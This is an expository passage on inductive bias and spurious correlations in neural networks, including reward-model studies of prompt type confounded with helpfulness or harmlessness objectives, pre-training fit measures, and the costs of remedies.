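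### Separate heads for separate objectives

A network can have a suitable structure and still lack the data to use it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) studied this problem in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They used reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Developers use the reward models' scores to train the chatbot.

In one dataset, some people judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. Those who judged helpfulness mostly asked for assistance, while those who judged harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, so the type of prompt revealed the person's objective. A reward model trained on this data could confuse the type of prompt with the objective, and then fail when someone who cares about helpfulness writes a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer.

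Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three networks. The basic one took the objective as an extra input. The second had shared layers followed by a separate output part, or head, for each objective. The third also had an opponent, a small network trained to predict the objective from the shared features, while the shared layers were trained to prevent this.

They varied how often the prompt type matched the objective in the 30,000 training examples. Accuracy on new examples in which the two did *not* match was:

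| Matching examples in training | Basic | Separate heads | Heads and opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training example matched, each head saw only one type of prompt, so the data did not directly limit its answers to the other type. The frozen bit caused the same problem. An ordinary held-out test would have been misleading, because the separate heads raised accuracy on matching examples from 64.1% to 67.9%.

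Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that separate heads make the network more robust to the correlation. The table only partly supports this. The heads' advantage over the basic network was largest at 50%, where there was no correlation, and shrank as the correlation grew. The basic network may have been poor at using an objective that was one extra number in a long list. The opponent provides better evidence of robustness, since its additional benefit grew from 0.8 points at 50% to 2.7 points at 80%.

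### Can we judge the fit before training?

A skeptic could object that we call a bias suitable only after it has worked. This is a serious objection. Teney and colleagues' 2025 study lists predicting the fit between an architecture and a dataset before training as an open problem, and their study of language models says that the choice still relies largely on trial and error. But we can calculate several relevant quantities without training the network in question:

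| Measure | What we need to know | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and sensitivity | The candidate rules | Which rule a given preference favors |
| Best predictor on noisy inputs | The target and the noise rate | Whether minimizing errors leads away from the target |
| Error bound for a symmetry | The labels of transformed inputs | Errors that the constraint makes unavoidable |
| Test for preferred orientations | Inputs without labels | Whether the data favor some orientations |
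| How often two features disagree | The values of both features | How much evidence separates them |

Peters and colleagues used the first two measures to choose their trap, and the transformers then behaved largely as predicted. For the last measure, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a formula. Suppose two answers differ in truthfulness and in how well they follow instructions, and both differences are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The share of pairs in which one answer is better on one feature and worse on the other is

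½ − arcsin(ρ)/π.

Only these pairs show how much each feature counts. In an experiment, the true preference gave a weight of ¼ to truthfulness and ¾ to following instructions, and the reward models had to learn this from the text:

| Correlation in training | Pairs that disagree, by the formula | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on disagreeing pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
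| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The formula ranks the four training sets correctly but doesn't predict the size of the drop. Accuracy on similar data barely changes. There is a gap of 4.8 points even without any correlation, perhaps because the total scores are closer together when the features disagree.

Other measures are less clearly available in advance. Li and colleagues' definition of alignment doesn't involve a trained network, but their practical test needs one, along with some clean labels. Yildirim presents the permutation task as a control on which the constraint should not help, but that expectation came from earlier studies of how trained networks solve such tasks. Such knowledge isn't available for most new problems.

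Most of the measures also require some knowledge of the target. They are useful when we know part of the answer, for example that the edges don't matter, or when we can list the candidate rules.

### What each remedy costs

Using more varied data often requires the fewest changes to the network, but someone has to know what to vary and then collect the data. A small amount can help a lot if the architecture can use it. In the preference study, increasing the number of mismatched examples from 0 to 3,000 out of 30,000 raised accuracy by 5.4 points for the network with heads and an opponent, but by only 1 point for the basic network. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend showing people pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, and asking them why they chose one over the other. Both cost more than recording choices from ordinary use.

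Weakening a constraint is easy to implement, though it usually slows training or requires more data. Without Yildirim's constraint, the network took up to 22 times as many epochs to learn addition, but it became able to learn permutations. If we don't know which kind of task we have, the unconstrained network may be the safer choice.

Changing the loss adds little computation, but we have to choose how much weight to give the new term, and we often lack the examples we need to choose well. The reward for sensitivity worked only within a narrow range, and the opponent network didn't help when the prompt type always matched the objective.

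Learning the bias takes the most computation. The 2025 method starts a new network each time it adjusts the activation curve, and for the algorithmic tasks in 2026, Teney and colleagues trained eight networks in parallel. Later networks can reuse the learned curves without repeating this work, but they run more slowly than networks with standard activation functions.

Learning a bias may also require held-out examples from the conditions in which the network will be used. To help transformers copy longer sequences, Teney and colleagues trained the weights on lengths of 2 to 10 and tuned the curves on lengths of up to 15. Accuracy on longer sequences improved but remained imperfect. Anyone who has such examples could first try simply adding them to the ordinary training set.
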